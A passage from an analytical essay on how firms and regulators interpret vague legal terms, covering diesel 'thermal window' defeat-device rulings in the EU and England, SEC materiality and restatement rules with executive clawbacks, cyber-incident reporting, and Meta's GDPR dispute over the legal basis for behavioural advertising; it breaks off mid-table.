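The KBA had accepted the carmakers' reading. In *GSMB Invest*, the dealer told the court that every manufacturer of Euro 5 diesels used a thermal window and that the KBA considered it lawful. The car in that case got its window from the repair ordered after the scandal. The Bundestag document *VW-Skandal Anforderungen an die Umrüstung der betroffenen Diesel-Pkw* records that the KBA told Volkswagen to remove the test-detecting software and make the cars comply. Volkswagen installed new software in this car in May 2017, and the KBA reviewed the update without objecting to its 15 to 33°C window. The Court of Justice later classified the new software as a defeat device too.

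The law was partly to blame. In the United States, a carmaker must list every device that adjusts its emission controls and explain why each one is not a defeat device. *Strengthening Defeat Device Regulation* (2016), by the ICCT, a clean transport research group, points out that the EU definition had no such link to disclosure. European carmakers could decide for themselves that a feature was harmless and therefore needed no explanation. The EU regulation also did not tell authorities how to judge whether an exception applied. Compulsory disclosure does not always prevent fraud, since Volkswagen used its test-detecting software in the US as well.

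But the EU's implementing rules required carmakers to tell the authorities how exhaust recirculation worked at low temperatures and how this affected emissions, so an authority either had this information or had failed to insist on it. In 2016 the German transport ministry ordered the KBA to start demanding, before each approval, a declaration of whether the car used engine-protection devices, how they worked and why they were necessary. The order, in a letter among the Bundestag's files, suggests that the KBA had not routinely asked for such reasons before. That spring, members of parliament were still asking which engine-protection arguments the KBA had accepted and whether it had consulted any other experts.

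Regulators also deferred to the companies' engineers. Manufacturers gave the British investigators evidence that, without temperature controls, parts of the recirculation system and the engine would be damaged and expensive for owners to repair. The investigators conceded that their tests could not show whether any particular manufacturer was reducing emissions as far as its system allowed. Manufacturers had also assured Britain's approval agency that they had not used prohibited defeat devices. A company could give that assurance if it sincerely believed the engine exception covered its thermal window, so the assurances reflected how companies read the law and did not establish how their cars behaved.

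Neither explanation accounts for what the German government did later. In January 2017 the European Commission published guidance under which a carmaker relying on the exception had to show that the engine would otherwise suffer "sudden and irreparable" damage, according to WardsAuto, a trade publication. The campaign group Transport & Environment welcomed the guidance in *EU 'defeat device' guidelines leave governments with no excuses*, but complained that it would not reach the millions of cars already sold. Yet in *GSMB Invest*, which an Austrian court referred to the Court of Justice in 2020, the German government supported the dealer's broad reading of the exception and argued that judges should balance the environment against manufacturers' economic interests.

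This fits the definition of capture through interpretation, because the regulator adopted the industry's reading and people living near busy roads breathed the resulting pollution. Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause it, which the public evidence described here does not provide. A government may protect a large domestic industry without being asked. Carmakers also had some choice of regulator, since one country's approval allowed sales across the EU. Of the cars in the British tests, the BMWs had Irish approvals and the Audi had one from Luxembourg. An authority that insisted on a strict reading might have lost applications to other countries.

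### The carmakers' defence and the Court's answers

The Court of Justice first interpreted the engine exception on December 17, 2020, in the French case. It ruled on thermal windows on July 14, 2022, in *GSMB Invest* and two companion cases, including *Porsche Inter Auto and Volkswagen* (2022). The table lists the arguments in *GSMB Invest*. The dealer made all of them, and the German government joined in those about deposits, sudden failure and cost.

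| Argument for the thermal window | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| "Normal" use means the conditions of the laboratory test | It means real driving in the EU, where temperatures below 15°C are normal |
| Deposits can block the valve and eventually damage the engine | Clogging and ageing are foreseeable, so they do not count as "damage" |
| The valve can jam without warning, and the car may lose power while overtaking | Only an immediate risk that makes driving dangerous can justify a device, and never one that operates for most of the year |
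| The window was state of the art, and alternatives cost more | A device is needed only if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved it, and cost is no excuse |

The carmakers' best argument was about the word "damage". An engine that slowly clogs up is damaged in ordinary English, and the Court accepted that neither the English nor the German word necessarily implies something sudden. But the exception requires a device both to protect the engine and to be necessary for safe operation, and an expensive repair does not usually put anyone in danger. Also, if the exception applied on most days of the year, little of the ban would remain.

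The carmakers' technical argument had merit but was incomplete. Recirculating more exhaust to cut NOx tends to raise fuel consumption and soot, so a carmaker has to compromise somewhere. However, another design recirculates exhaust after the filter has removed most of the soot, which lowers the risk of clogging. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, an English judgment on 20 sample cars, records that Renault and Nissan already used this design alongside the ordinary one in their Euro 5 cars, whereas the Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars did not. The design did not remove every problem, since the claimants alleged defeat devices in the Renaults and Nissans too, but its use makes it harder to argue that no alternative existed.

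Article 10 of the regulation allowed approvals from July 2, 2007. The Court rejected the clogging argument more than 13 years later and the thermal window 15 years later. These are upper limits on the delay, because carmakers may not have used the reading immediately. Counting from around 2009, when the period examined in the English lawsuits begins, the delays are about 11 and 13 years. Almost five years of this came after governments had published their road tests. A Euro 5 car driven 15,000 kilometres a year emits about 17 kilograms of NOx at the British road average, compared with 2.7 at the laboratory limit, although thermal windows explain only part of the difference.

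### A different answer in London

Around 1.6 million car owners sued manufacturers in England, and the trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The owners alleged roughly 40 devices, most of which made the emission controls work well in the test and less well outside it. They did not accuse any of these companies of using Volkswagen's software. According to Crown Office Chambers (2026), whose barristers represented Renault, the manufacturers replied that the devices were appropriate responses to the difficulties of combustion in varied conditions.

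Cockerill thought both sides had gone too far. On the owners' reading, a device that slightly reduced recirculation for a moment at −10°C would be illegal, and perhaps every Euro 5 and Euro 6 car would contain an illegal device. Some manufacturers' arguments would have come close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as the car passed the test.

On July 10, 2026, the High Court rejected most of the claims. According to its official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense the test or its boundaries and must be intended to make the emission controls work better during the test. Weaker controls on the road were not enough to qualify. The court found unlawful devices in three of the 20 cars. One was a coolant control in a Mercedes, with a timer that lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes had removed it in a 2015 update. The other, in two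 Peugeot-Citroën models, was a fuel injection setting that ran for only one second in a road test.

The High Court accepted the carmakers' definition of a defeat device, but not their reading of the engine exception. Like the Court of Justice, Cockerill held that only an immediate risk of damage that makes driving hazardous would qualify, and that the manufacturer would have to prove it. The Court of Justice's December 2020 ruling still bound the High Court because it came two weeks before the Brexit transition ended, but the July 2022 ruling on thermal windows did not. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), call the result a significant divergence from much of Europe.

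The disagreement weakens the case for calling every thermal window cynical, because an experienced judge heard months of evidence and largely accepted the manufacturers' view of what the ban covers. It also shows that the definition can decide many of the claims. In a follow-up decision, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, Constable (2026) reported the claimants' calculation that they would have proved unlawful devices in 12 of the 20 cars if Cockerill had accepted their definition. That is so even though she took "normal" conditions to mean 3 to 30°C, a much narrower range than the −15 to 40°C the claimants wanted.

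Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that in October Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, though they can still ask the Court of Appeal for it. Constable postponed the trial on compensation for every manufacturer except Mercedes, which told the court that its customers had lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

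### Letting outsiders challenge an approval

When an authority approves a car, the company and the authority both want the approval to stand. A buyer can sue the dealer or manufacturer, as the Austrian buyer did in *GSMB Invest*, but the model stays on the market even if the buyer wins. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, tried to challenge the KBA's approval of a Volkswagen software update with a thermal window, but German procedural law blocked the challenge. In November 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that such groups must be able to go to a national court to challenge approvals that may breach the ban on defeat devices.

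This remedy helps when the regulator agrees with the company. In the cleaning-spray example, the regulator noticed the untested product 25 percent of the time and sued in half of those cases. If an outside group could also sue, and this raised the share of noticed cases that led to a lawsuit to 80 percent, the expected penalty would rise from $750,000 to $1.2 million, and testing would be cheaper than risking the penalty. A group that wins a challenge to an approval does not collect a fine, but the company may have to repair its cars or stop selling them, which can cost more than a fine.

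The right to sue is of little use to a group that cannot find out how a car behaves. The Department for Transport describes two other changes that make this easier. Carmakers must now declare any feature that might weaken emission controls in real use. Since 2017, new models must also pass a test on public roads. Independent organisations may run their own road tests on cars already on sale and use the results to question an approval. The road test also replaces the argument about "normal" use with a numerical limit, initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A carmaker can still claim that its engine needs protecting, but the car must stay under the road limit across a wide range of weather and driving conditions.

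## Listed companies and what counts as "material"

A company listed on a US stock exchange decides for itself, usually with its lawyers or auditor, whether a fact is "material" and therefore belongs in its reports. It makes this judgment about mergers, accounting mistakes and computer break-ins, among other things. Nobody approves most of what it tells investors, whereas a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model. Listed companies have to publish their corrected accounts, so researchers can compare some judgments about accounting mistakes with the size of the mistakes. They can't do this with a New York employer's private view of its hiring software.

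### Why the Supreme Court feared too much disclosure

The legal definition of "material" comes from a dispute over a takeover. TSC Industries asked its shareholders to approve a sale to National Industries. The document it sent them reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal but left out unfavourable information from a later letter by the same bank. Northway, a shareholder, sued. An appeals court held that this and other omissions were material because the word covered all facts that a reasonable shareholder "might consider important".

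In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected as too broad a definition of "material" that covered any fact a reasonable investor might consider important. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. A reasonable investor might care about the closure of one small warehouse but would seldom change a decision because of it.

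The Court worried that a low threshold, which would make companies liable for leaving out minor facts, might lead managers to protect themselves by disclosing everything. In a passage that the law firm Bracewell quotes in *Materiality in Review* (2024), the Court warned that this would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this kind of over-compliance. An unnecessary test on a cleaning spray wastes the company's money, but an unnecessary disclosure also harms the investors the law protects, because it wastes their time and can hide an important fact among minor ones. A regulator therefore cannot simply choose the broadest reading to be safe.

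### The 5 percent rule

Accountants needed something easier to apply, and many settled on a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent, usually of profit, is unlikely to be material. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, staff at the SEC (1999), the Securities and Exchange Commission, accepted the rule as a first step but not as a substitute for a full analysis. A small error can be material because of what it does. Audit Analytics' *Literature Review*, from a firm that sells data on accounting errors, lists the bulletin's factors, which include whether the error:

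- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in the trend of earnings;
- lets the company meet analysts' forecasts;
- keeps the company within the terms of a loan or a regulation;
- raises managers' pay;
- conceals an illegal transaction.

A fixed limit of 5 percent would be as easy to exploit as the 75 percent threshold for leases. But without one, companies can argue that an error well above 5 percent is immaterial, and many have.

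The bulletin is staff guidance without the force of law, but accountants rely on it. The accounting firm Grant Thornton includes it in *Evaluating and correcting financial statement errors*, a January 2026 guide. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting standards, tried to clarify the meaning of "material" in 2015. Critics objected that its proposals would give companies more discretion, and in 2018 the board scaled them back and returned to an earlier definition.

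### Two ways to correct an error

Whether an accounting error is material determines how publicly a company has to correct it. Paul Munter, the SEC's acting chief accountant, explained in *Assessing Materiality* (2022) that if an error is material to accounts a company has already published, the company must restate them and promptly tell investors not to rely on the old ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement.

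An error may be immaterial to the old accounts but too large to correct in this year's accounts without distorting them. The company can then correct the old figures when it next publishes them beside the current ones, with a note explaining the change. This is called a "little r" restatement, or revision, and the company doesn't have to issue a separate warning. If an error is immaterial to both the old accounts and this year's, the company can include the correction in this year's figures, which accountants call an out-of-period adjustment.

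Suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million in each of the past three years, then finds that it left out $4 million of repair costs each year. Leaving tax aside, it overstated each year's profit by 4 percent, which is below the rule of thumb. But if the company charged the missing $12 million to this year, a profit of $100 million would fall to $88 million, and investors would think the business was doing much worse than it was. The company therefore revises the old figures to $96 million a year, and investors first learn of the change in its next annual report.

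Now suppose that analysts had forecast $98 million for the second of those years, and that the chief executive received a $2 million bonus for reaching that figure. The error is still 4 percent, but it hid a missed forecast and raised the chief executive's pay, both of which are on the bulletin's list. The case for a full restatement is now strong. The company could reply that nobody buying its shares today cares about a forecast from two years ago. Some companies have made similar arguments, but Munter found them unpersuasive because, by that reasoning, hardly any error in past accounts could be material.

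Managers have good reasons to prefer the quiet correction. As Munter noted, a full restatement can lower the share price, prompt lawsuits, draw regulators' attention and damage the company's reputation, and executives may have to return part of their pay.

### Why quiet corrections became more common

Revisions rose from about 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020, according to Audit Analytics figures that Munter cited. The total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020. Some people attribute the change mainly to better internal controls and audits, which would catch mistakes while they are still small. Munter did not dismiss this explanation, but reported that some companies' analyses "appear to be biased" toward finding an error immaterial.

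Accounting guidance may have contributed too. In 2006 SEC staff told companies to consider how errors from earlier years affect the current accounts. The company with the missing repair costs has to revise its figures only because three small errors add up to a large one, so the guidance probably led to more revisions like this.

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, studied errors that managers had judged immaterial. Their sample contained 3,559 corrections from October 2008 to December 2015, according to a summary from Choudhary's university (Eller College of Management, *New Research from the Eller College Shows Immaterial Errors Point to Control*, 2021). Over that period the frequency of immaterial corrections rose from 4 percent to more than 10 percent, while that of material ones fell from 3.2 to 1.5 percent. The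 summary describes these trends as consistent with managers fixing minor problems before they become severe.

Material corrections fell by 1.7 percentage points, while immaterial ones rose by more than 6. Unless serious errors were also becoming more common, relabelling material errors as immaterial can explain less than a third of the increase. But 1.7 points is about half of the material corrections at the start of the period, so even a modest amount of relabelling could have hidden many serious errors from investors.

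Share prices fell modestly on average when companies disclosed the corrections, and fell further when a correction reduced profit or involved several issues. The errors also predicted later errors, weaknesses in internal controls and SEC letters of inquiry. These findings make the errors sound material, but investors may have been reacting to what the errors revealed about the company's bookkeeping, and a wrong figure can be a useful warning without having misled anyone when the company published it. In an earlier version of the study, the errors that companies called immaterial were much smaller on average than the material ones, though the two groups overlapped in size. Some overlap is to be expected if companies follow the SEC's guidance and consider more than an error's size.

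### Whether pay affected the choice

Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, tested the companies' motives more directly. Some companies had clawback policies that let them recover executives' bonuses, but only after a full restatement, so an executive could keep a bonus if the company called the error immaterial. Thompson checked companies' revisions against the SEC's guidance and common numerical benchmarks, and found that 29 percent of the revisions met at least one criterion for materiality.

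That 29 percent may include revisions that broke no rule, because the guidance tells companies to weigh all the circumstances, and an error can meet one criterion and still be immaterial overall. The comparison between companies is better evidence. Revisions that meet a criterion innocently should be about as common whether or not executives could lose their bonuses, but these suspect revisions were 15 to 29 percent more likely when managers faced a clawback.

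Companies chose whether to adopt these policies, so adopters may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their corrections. But the result was stronger when the policy allowed recovery without misconduct and when the correction significantly reduced past profit. Executives had the most to lose in those cases, and a general difference between adopters and other companies would not obviously produce that pattern.

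The size of the effect is less certain. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier version of the study, Thompson reported that 45 percent of revisions met a criterion. In that version, companies with clawbacks were also more than 2.5 times as likely as others to report a material error as a revision. The published estimates are much smaller, so the results evidently depend on the sample and the method.

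In that earlier version, investors reacted more strongly to the suspect revisions than to the others. The difference appeared over the month of the announcement but not over three days, which suggests that investors took time to notice. A full restatement would have alerted them at once.

### How companies defended their judgments

Companies can interpret "material" strategically and still be open about it. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson read the letters in which SEC staff questioned companies about particular errors. In most cases, managers had called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often in several periods and by a wide margin. They tended to acknowledge the error's size and argue that other considerations mattered more.

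The SEC had chosen to question these companies, so errors above 5 percent are probably less common among revisions in general. The managers' candour is also somewhat in their favour, because someone hiding a bad judgment would be unlikely to volunteer the percentage. But they risked little by disclosing it, since the SEC rarely challenged the judgments, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*. The agency may fear causing unnecessary restatements.

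The 1999 bulletin lists factors that can make a small error material, but Munter wrote that companies often used them to argue that a large error was not. Others argued that their competitors had made the same mistake, or that a second error had cancelled out the first. If the company that left out $4 million of repair costs had also overstated its rent by $4 million, its profit would have been correct, but both costs would have been wrong. Munter answered that companies must first consider each error separately.

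This is only partly capture through interpretation, because SEC staff publicly rejected the companies' arguments and the industry's reading did not become the official one. But if the staff ask for a company's analysis and then let the matter drop, that company's reading determines the outcome.

### Recovering bonuses after either kind of correction

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to make clawbacks compulsory for listed companies. The SEC adopted the rule 12 years later, in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022). The rule requires stock exchanges to set their own clawback standards, which took effect on October 2, 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*. When a company corrects its financial results, it must recover the part of any bonus that executives would not have earned on the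 corrected figures, even if no one did anything wrong.

The rule applies to revisions as well as full restatements. An SEC staff memo, quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Compensation Clawbacks*, had suggested that covering both would probably reduce managers' incentive to choose revisions, which are less conspicuous. The SEC cited Thompson's study several times. Thompson, who then taught at North Dakota State University, told the university (NDSU, 2022) that the findings had probably been one of the reasons for the change.

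The table shows what happens to a bonus that an executive received because of the error.

| | Full restatement | Revision | Out-of-period adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error is material to the old accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Error is material to this year's accounts if left alone or corrected all at once | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Company must warn investors separately | Yes | No | No |
| Executive repays under the voluntary policies that Thompson studied | Yes | No | No |
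| Executive repays under the SEC's rule | Yes | Yes | No |

Calling the error immaterial used to save the chief executive in the repair-cost example $2 million. It no longer does, because the SEC's rule requires the company to recover the bonus either way. The other reasons to avoid a full restatement remain, including the lawsuits and the fall in the share price.

The rule also creates a new incentive at a lower threshold. Suppose the company had left out only $1.5 million of repair costs a year. The three-year total of $4.5 million would be below 5 percent of this year's profit, so the company could include it in this year's figures, and nobody would have to repay anything. If the chief executive had beaten a bonus target by less than $1.5 million, the choice between a revision and an adjustment would now matter as much as the choice between a restatement and a revision once did. But errors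 at this threshold are smaller, so fewer bonuses will depend on them. Researchers could repeat Thompson's test at this lower threshold once companies have made enough corrections under the new rule.

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) called the rule unnecessarily broad, partly because it covers revisions, and wanted boards to decide when recovering pay makes sense. Trotter (2025), a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argued in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?* that the rule exceeds the statute. Congress required recovery after a restatement due to a company's "material noncompliance" with reporting requirements. A company could argue that an error immaterial to the accounts it misstated does not qualify. The SEC could answer that the error would be material to the current accounts if nobody corrected the old ones. After *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between these readings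 without deferring to the SEC.

The rule was still in force in late 2026, although the SEC was reconsidering much of what companies must disclose about executive pay. In August, Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) listed clawback requirements among the areas that might change. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on November 13, would change how companies report clawbacks but would not amend Rule 10D-1, which requires the recovery itself.

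The same proposal would let companies decide more often what is material. They now have to disclose all compensation for the named executives, but would instead disclose "material information relevant to an assessment" of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the risk of liability may shift from formatting mistakes to material omissions. The law firm advises companies to document how they decide what is material. Many companies and their advisers had complained that the current rules were burdensome, while investors were more supportive of them.

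### Reporting hacks that may not have mattered

Companies seem to have behaved quite differently under a rule on cyber incidents that also uses the word "material". The SEC adopted the rule in 2023, and companies began to comply that December. A company that decides a cyber incident is material must report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, within four business days of that decision, not of the break-in. The company may not delay the decision unreasonably. An obvious way to keep a hack quiet would therefore be to read "material" narrowly and decide that the hack was immaterial.

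Many early reports under Item 1.05 instead stated that the company had not found the incident material or had not yet decided whether it was. In 2024 SEC staff asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, which covers other events that a company chooses to announce. The staff were concerned that investors would mistake minor incidents for important ones and perhaps overlook the important ones. The Supreme Court had expressed a similar concern in 1976.

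The consequences of being too cautious help explain the difference. A company that calls an accounting error material has to withdraw its accounts and invites lawsuits. A company that files a cyber report too readily may get a day of bad press, but its customers might have learned of the hack anyway, and it can state in the report that the damage was small. Staying silent would be riskier, because the rule was new and nobody knew how strictly the SEC would apply it. The definition of "material" is the same in both cases, but companies lean towards whichever answer does them less harm.

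This comparison is limited because the two groups of companies are not the same and no study cited here follows one company's decisions on both questions. The cyber reports also cover only the incidents that companies chose to reveal, so some companies could be over-reporting while others stay silent.

The SEC's enforcement cases give some reason to think that it did. In 2024 the agency settled with four companies, including the technology firm Unisys, that it accused of misleading investors by making serious break-ins linked to a hack of the software company SolarWinds sound minor or hypothetical. The companies' statements predated the 2023 rule, and a settlement does not prove an accusation.

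The agency had also sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security over their disclosures, but it ended that case on November 20, 2025, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reports that by January 2026 lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement but still advised companies to report material incidents accurately and on time.

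Banks have asked the SEC to abolish the reporting duty. Five associations petitioned against it in May 2025, arguing, according to LexBlog, that public disclosure conflicts with other rules under which companies report incidents confidentially. In April 2026 the same five groups asked the SEC to rescind the rule's main requirements or narrow them significantly, according to Free Writings' summary of SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). Opponents also argue that a public report gives attackers a roadmap. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, told American Banker that this "is a stretch" (*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*).

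The rule was still in effect in January 2026. American Banker later reported that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, was reviewing it, and that a commissioner who had voted against it was now in the majority. Weaker enforcement could help show why companies reported so much. If they were mainly afraid of penalties, voluntary reports should become rarer as the SEC brings fewer cases. If customers and investors had come to expect the reports, companies would have a reason to continue even without the rule.

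## Privacy law, "necessary for a contract" and "significant risk of harm"

A listed company can usually call an accounting error immaterial without being overruled. Under European privacy law, though, regulators in other countries can overrule a company's reading of the law even after its own regulator has accepted it. They did so in a long dispute with Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over whether it needed its users' data to perform its contract with them.

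The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, took effect on May 25, 2018. It allows a company to use personal data only under one of six legal bases, and the company is the first to decide which one applies. Meta has relied on three of them for behavioural advertising, the practice of choosing ads for people by tracking what they do.

| Legal basis | What the company must show | What a user can do | When Meta relied on it in the EU |
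|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user agreed freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information | Refuse, or withdraw consent later | Until May 2018, and again from November 2023 |
| Contract | The data is necessary to perform a contract with the user | Stop using the service | May 2018 to April 2023 |
| Legitimate interests | The data is necessary for a lawful interest that the user's own interests do not outweigh | Object, after which the company must stop using the data for direct marketing | April to November 2023 |

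An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, so it can use the address without asking for consent. It does not need to know which other shops the customer visits, even if that would help it sell more. Many cases are less clear, because "necessary" could mean useful, normal in the industry or impossible to do without. The definition matters a great deal to a company that depends on advertising. If it relies on consent, some users will refuse, but if it relies on a contract, users can refuse only by giving up the service.

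### From consent to contract

Facebook had relied on users' consent to process their data for advertising. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, it required users to accept new terms of service to keep their accounts. Meta treated each acceptance as a contract for a personalised service that included personalised ads, and argued that it needed the data to perform that contract.

Meta's tracking went on much as before, but the company changed the legal basis for it just as the rules on consent became stricter. The timing is good but not conclusive evidence that Meta's reading of the law was strategic. The new law gave every company a reason to review its legal bases that spring.

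The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on the day the law took effect. It alleged that Facebook had forced users to consent, and noyb (2021) later called Facebook's reliance on a contract a "consent bypass".

Meta's argument was reasonable, since a company may offer a service that it can provide only by learning about its users, just as a tailor needs a customer's measurements to make a suit. Its weakness was that Meta wrote the contract. If a company can put tracking into its terms and then call the tracking necessary to perform them, the word "necessary" excludes nothing. OpenAI's defence of its safety framework had a similar weakness, because it relied on what the company had meant by its own text.

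Few users saw the arrangement as Meta did. In a Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Facebook users, reported in noyb's *Irish DPC greenlights Facebook's "GDPR bypass"*, 64 percent thought they had given consent and only 1.6 percent, or 16 people, thought they had made a contract about advertising. The group commissioned the survey, and most people have never had to tell one legal basis from another. Still, if almost nobody knew they had ordered personalised advertising, it is hard to describe it as what they signed up for.

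### The Irish regulator's draft

Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) led the investigation on behalf of the EU. The DPC's draft decision on Facebook, which noyb published in October 2021, accepted Meta's reading.

According to the law firm Hausfeld's *Irish Data Protection Commission forced into u-turn on Meta's breaches*, the DPC thought that data could be necessary for a contract even if the contract could be performed without it. It considered behavioural advertising a core part of the service that Facebook offered and users accepted, and it believed that Facebook had set this out clearly. Meta could therefore, in principle, rely on the contract. Verfassungsblog's *Why are you on Facebook?* (2021) criticises this reasoning in its title and subtitle, which suggest that the DPC thinks people use Facebook for the targeted advertising.

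The draft did not entirely favour Facebook. *Facebook allowed by Irish watchdog to flout GDPR's consent requirements, Schrems complains* (Newman and Krupa, 2021) reported that the DPC proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million and wanted Facebook to make its terms more transparent. The demand for transparency is hard to reconcile with treating advertising as the core of the deal, because users can hardly have accepted that if the terms did not properly explain how Facebook used their data. The proposed fine was roughly 0.048 percent of Facebook's global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *DPC seeking penalty of up to €36m against Facebook*. That is about one eightieth of the 4 percent maximum under the GDPR.

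### How other regulators overruled it

Under the GDPR, the lead regulator must send its draft decision to regulators in the other countries concerned, and they can object. If the lead regulator rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together all the national regulators, settles the dispute with a decision that the lead regulator must follow.

Several regulators objected to the Irish drafts. An objection has to be "relevant and reasoned", another phrase open to dispute. The DPC was the first to apply this test, but it did not have the final word on that question either. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2022), which concerns Instagram, records that the DPC considered the objections neither relevant nor reasoned.

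On December 5, 2022, the European Data Protection Board adopted binding decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In the Facebook decision, *Binding Decision 3/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2022), and the Instagram decision, the Board rejected Meta's reliance on a contract as the legal basis for behavioural advertising. The WhatsApp decision concerned the use of data to improve the service.

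The DPC adopted its final decisions on Facebook and Instagram on December 31 and announced them in January 2023. According to the EDPB's *Ireland* (2023), the decisions incorporated the Board's legal assessment. SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023) reports that the DPC fined the company €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and ordered it to comply within three months. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches*, the other regulators had also asked for higher fines.

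The Facebook fine was about six to seven times the amount in the draft. But if the proposed €36 million was 0.048 percent of Facebook's revenue, the two fines together came to about half a percent of annual revenue, or two days' worth. By then, Meta had relied on its reading for more than four and a half years. Fines of that size do little to discourage a company from trying a generous reading first. The order to comply was more serious because it affected the business itself.

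### From contract to legitimate interests, and back to consent

In April 2023 Meta switched its legal basis for behavioural advertising to legitimate interests. Users could then object, but the tracking continued unless they did.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on both bases on July 4, 2023, in a case that began with Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, rather than with noyb or a privacy regulator. The authority had treated Facebook's data collection as an abuse of its dominant position, and Meta had challenged it in court. DLA Piper's *CJEU's landmark decision in Meta vs Bundeskartellamt* (2023) explains that the ruling lets competition regulators examine whether a company complies with the GDPR. They too can therefore dispute a company's reading of the law.

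The Court held that using data is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable", meaning that the contract's main purpose could not be achieved without it. It left the final decision to the German court but doubted that personalised content met this test, according to SCL. The Court also held that Meta could not justify personalised advertising as a legitimate interest without users' consent, even though the advertising pays for Facebook. The contract test is very close to the one the DPC had refused to apply, which strengthens the case that the DPC misread the law.

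Later that month Norway's regulator used an emergency procedure to ban Meta from relying on either basis for behavioural advertising in Norway. At the end of October, the Board told the DPC to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

In November 2023 Meta went back to consent, but users had to either agree to the tracking or pay a monthly fee. Meta relied on a passage in the July ruling under which users who refuse must have access to an equivalent service, if necessary for an "appropriate fee". The dispute moved from what "necessary" means to whether people consent freely when refusing costs money. In April 2024 the Board concluded that, in most cases, large platforms cannot obtain valid consent if users can only agree or pay.

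The European Commission objected under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for not offering users a version of the service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give EU users such an option from January 2026.

Each time an authority rejected one reading, Meta adopted another that let it keep as much of its advertising business as possible. That looks strategic, although a company that obeyed each ruling and conceded nothing further would behave the same way.

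### Was the Irish regulator captured?

The evidence that Meta influenced the DPC comes mostly from noyb. It says a letter from Facebook shows that the company and the DPC discussed and agreed on the use of a contract in ten meetings. Facebook later cited these meetings in its submissions. noyb also obtained documents from the Board through a freedom of information request. It says they show that the DPC tried to write a similar approach for social media into the Board's guidelines on contracts, and that other regulators criticised it harshly. One regulator wrote that the interpretation "undermines the system".

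The DPC defended its position on legal grounds, writing in the draft decision that it was "simply not persuaded" by the other regulators' guidelines. The guidelines were not binding and the Court of Justice had not yet ruled, so a regulator acting in good faith could have disagreed with them. The meetings are also less damning than they sound, because the GDPR requires regulators to make companies aware of their duties, and a large company would naturally want to discuss a new law. Facebook cited the meetings because it thought they helped its case, but that does not establish that the DPC had approved anything.

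After it lost, the DPC sued the Board, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers by also instructing it to open a new investigation into Meta's wider use of data. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. The DPC may have sued to protect Meta or to protect its own independence.

For several years, a regulator accepted a company's reading, and the users the law was supposed to protect lost the right to refuse. That is close to capture through interpretation, but the draft never became final. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires the industry to have caused the shift deliberately. The ten meetings are stronger evidence of company involvement than anything public about Germany's approval of thermal windows, but noyb was a party to the dispute and chose which documents to emphasise. Ireland also had an economic reason to be accommodating without any persuasion, since it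 hosts the European headquarters of many technology companies. Meeting minutes showing who first proposed the contract argument would be better evidence.

### Why the review worked, and why it was slow

Review by other regulators worked because they could overrule the DPC and had less to lose by doing so. The DPC also had to show them its reasoning in writing. No similar review took place for diesel cars, because other countries' authorities did not have to examine the reasons for an approval.

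The review could start only once there was a draft to review, and most of the delay came before that.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
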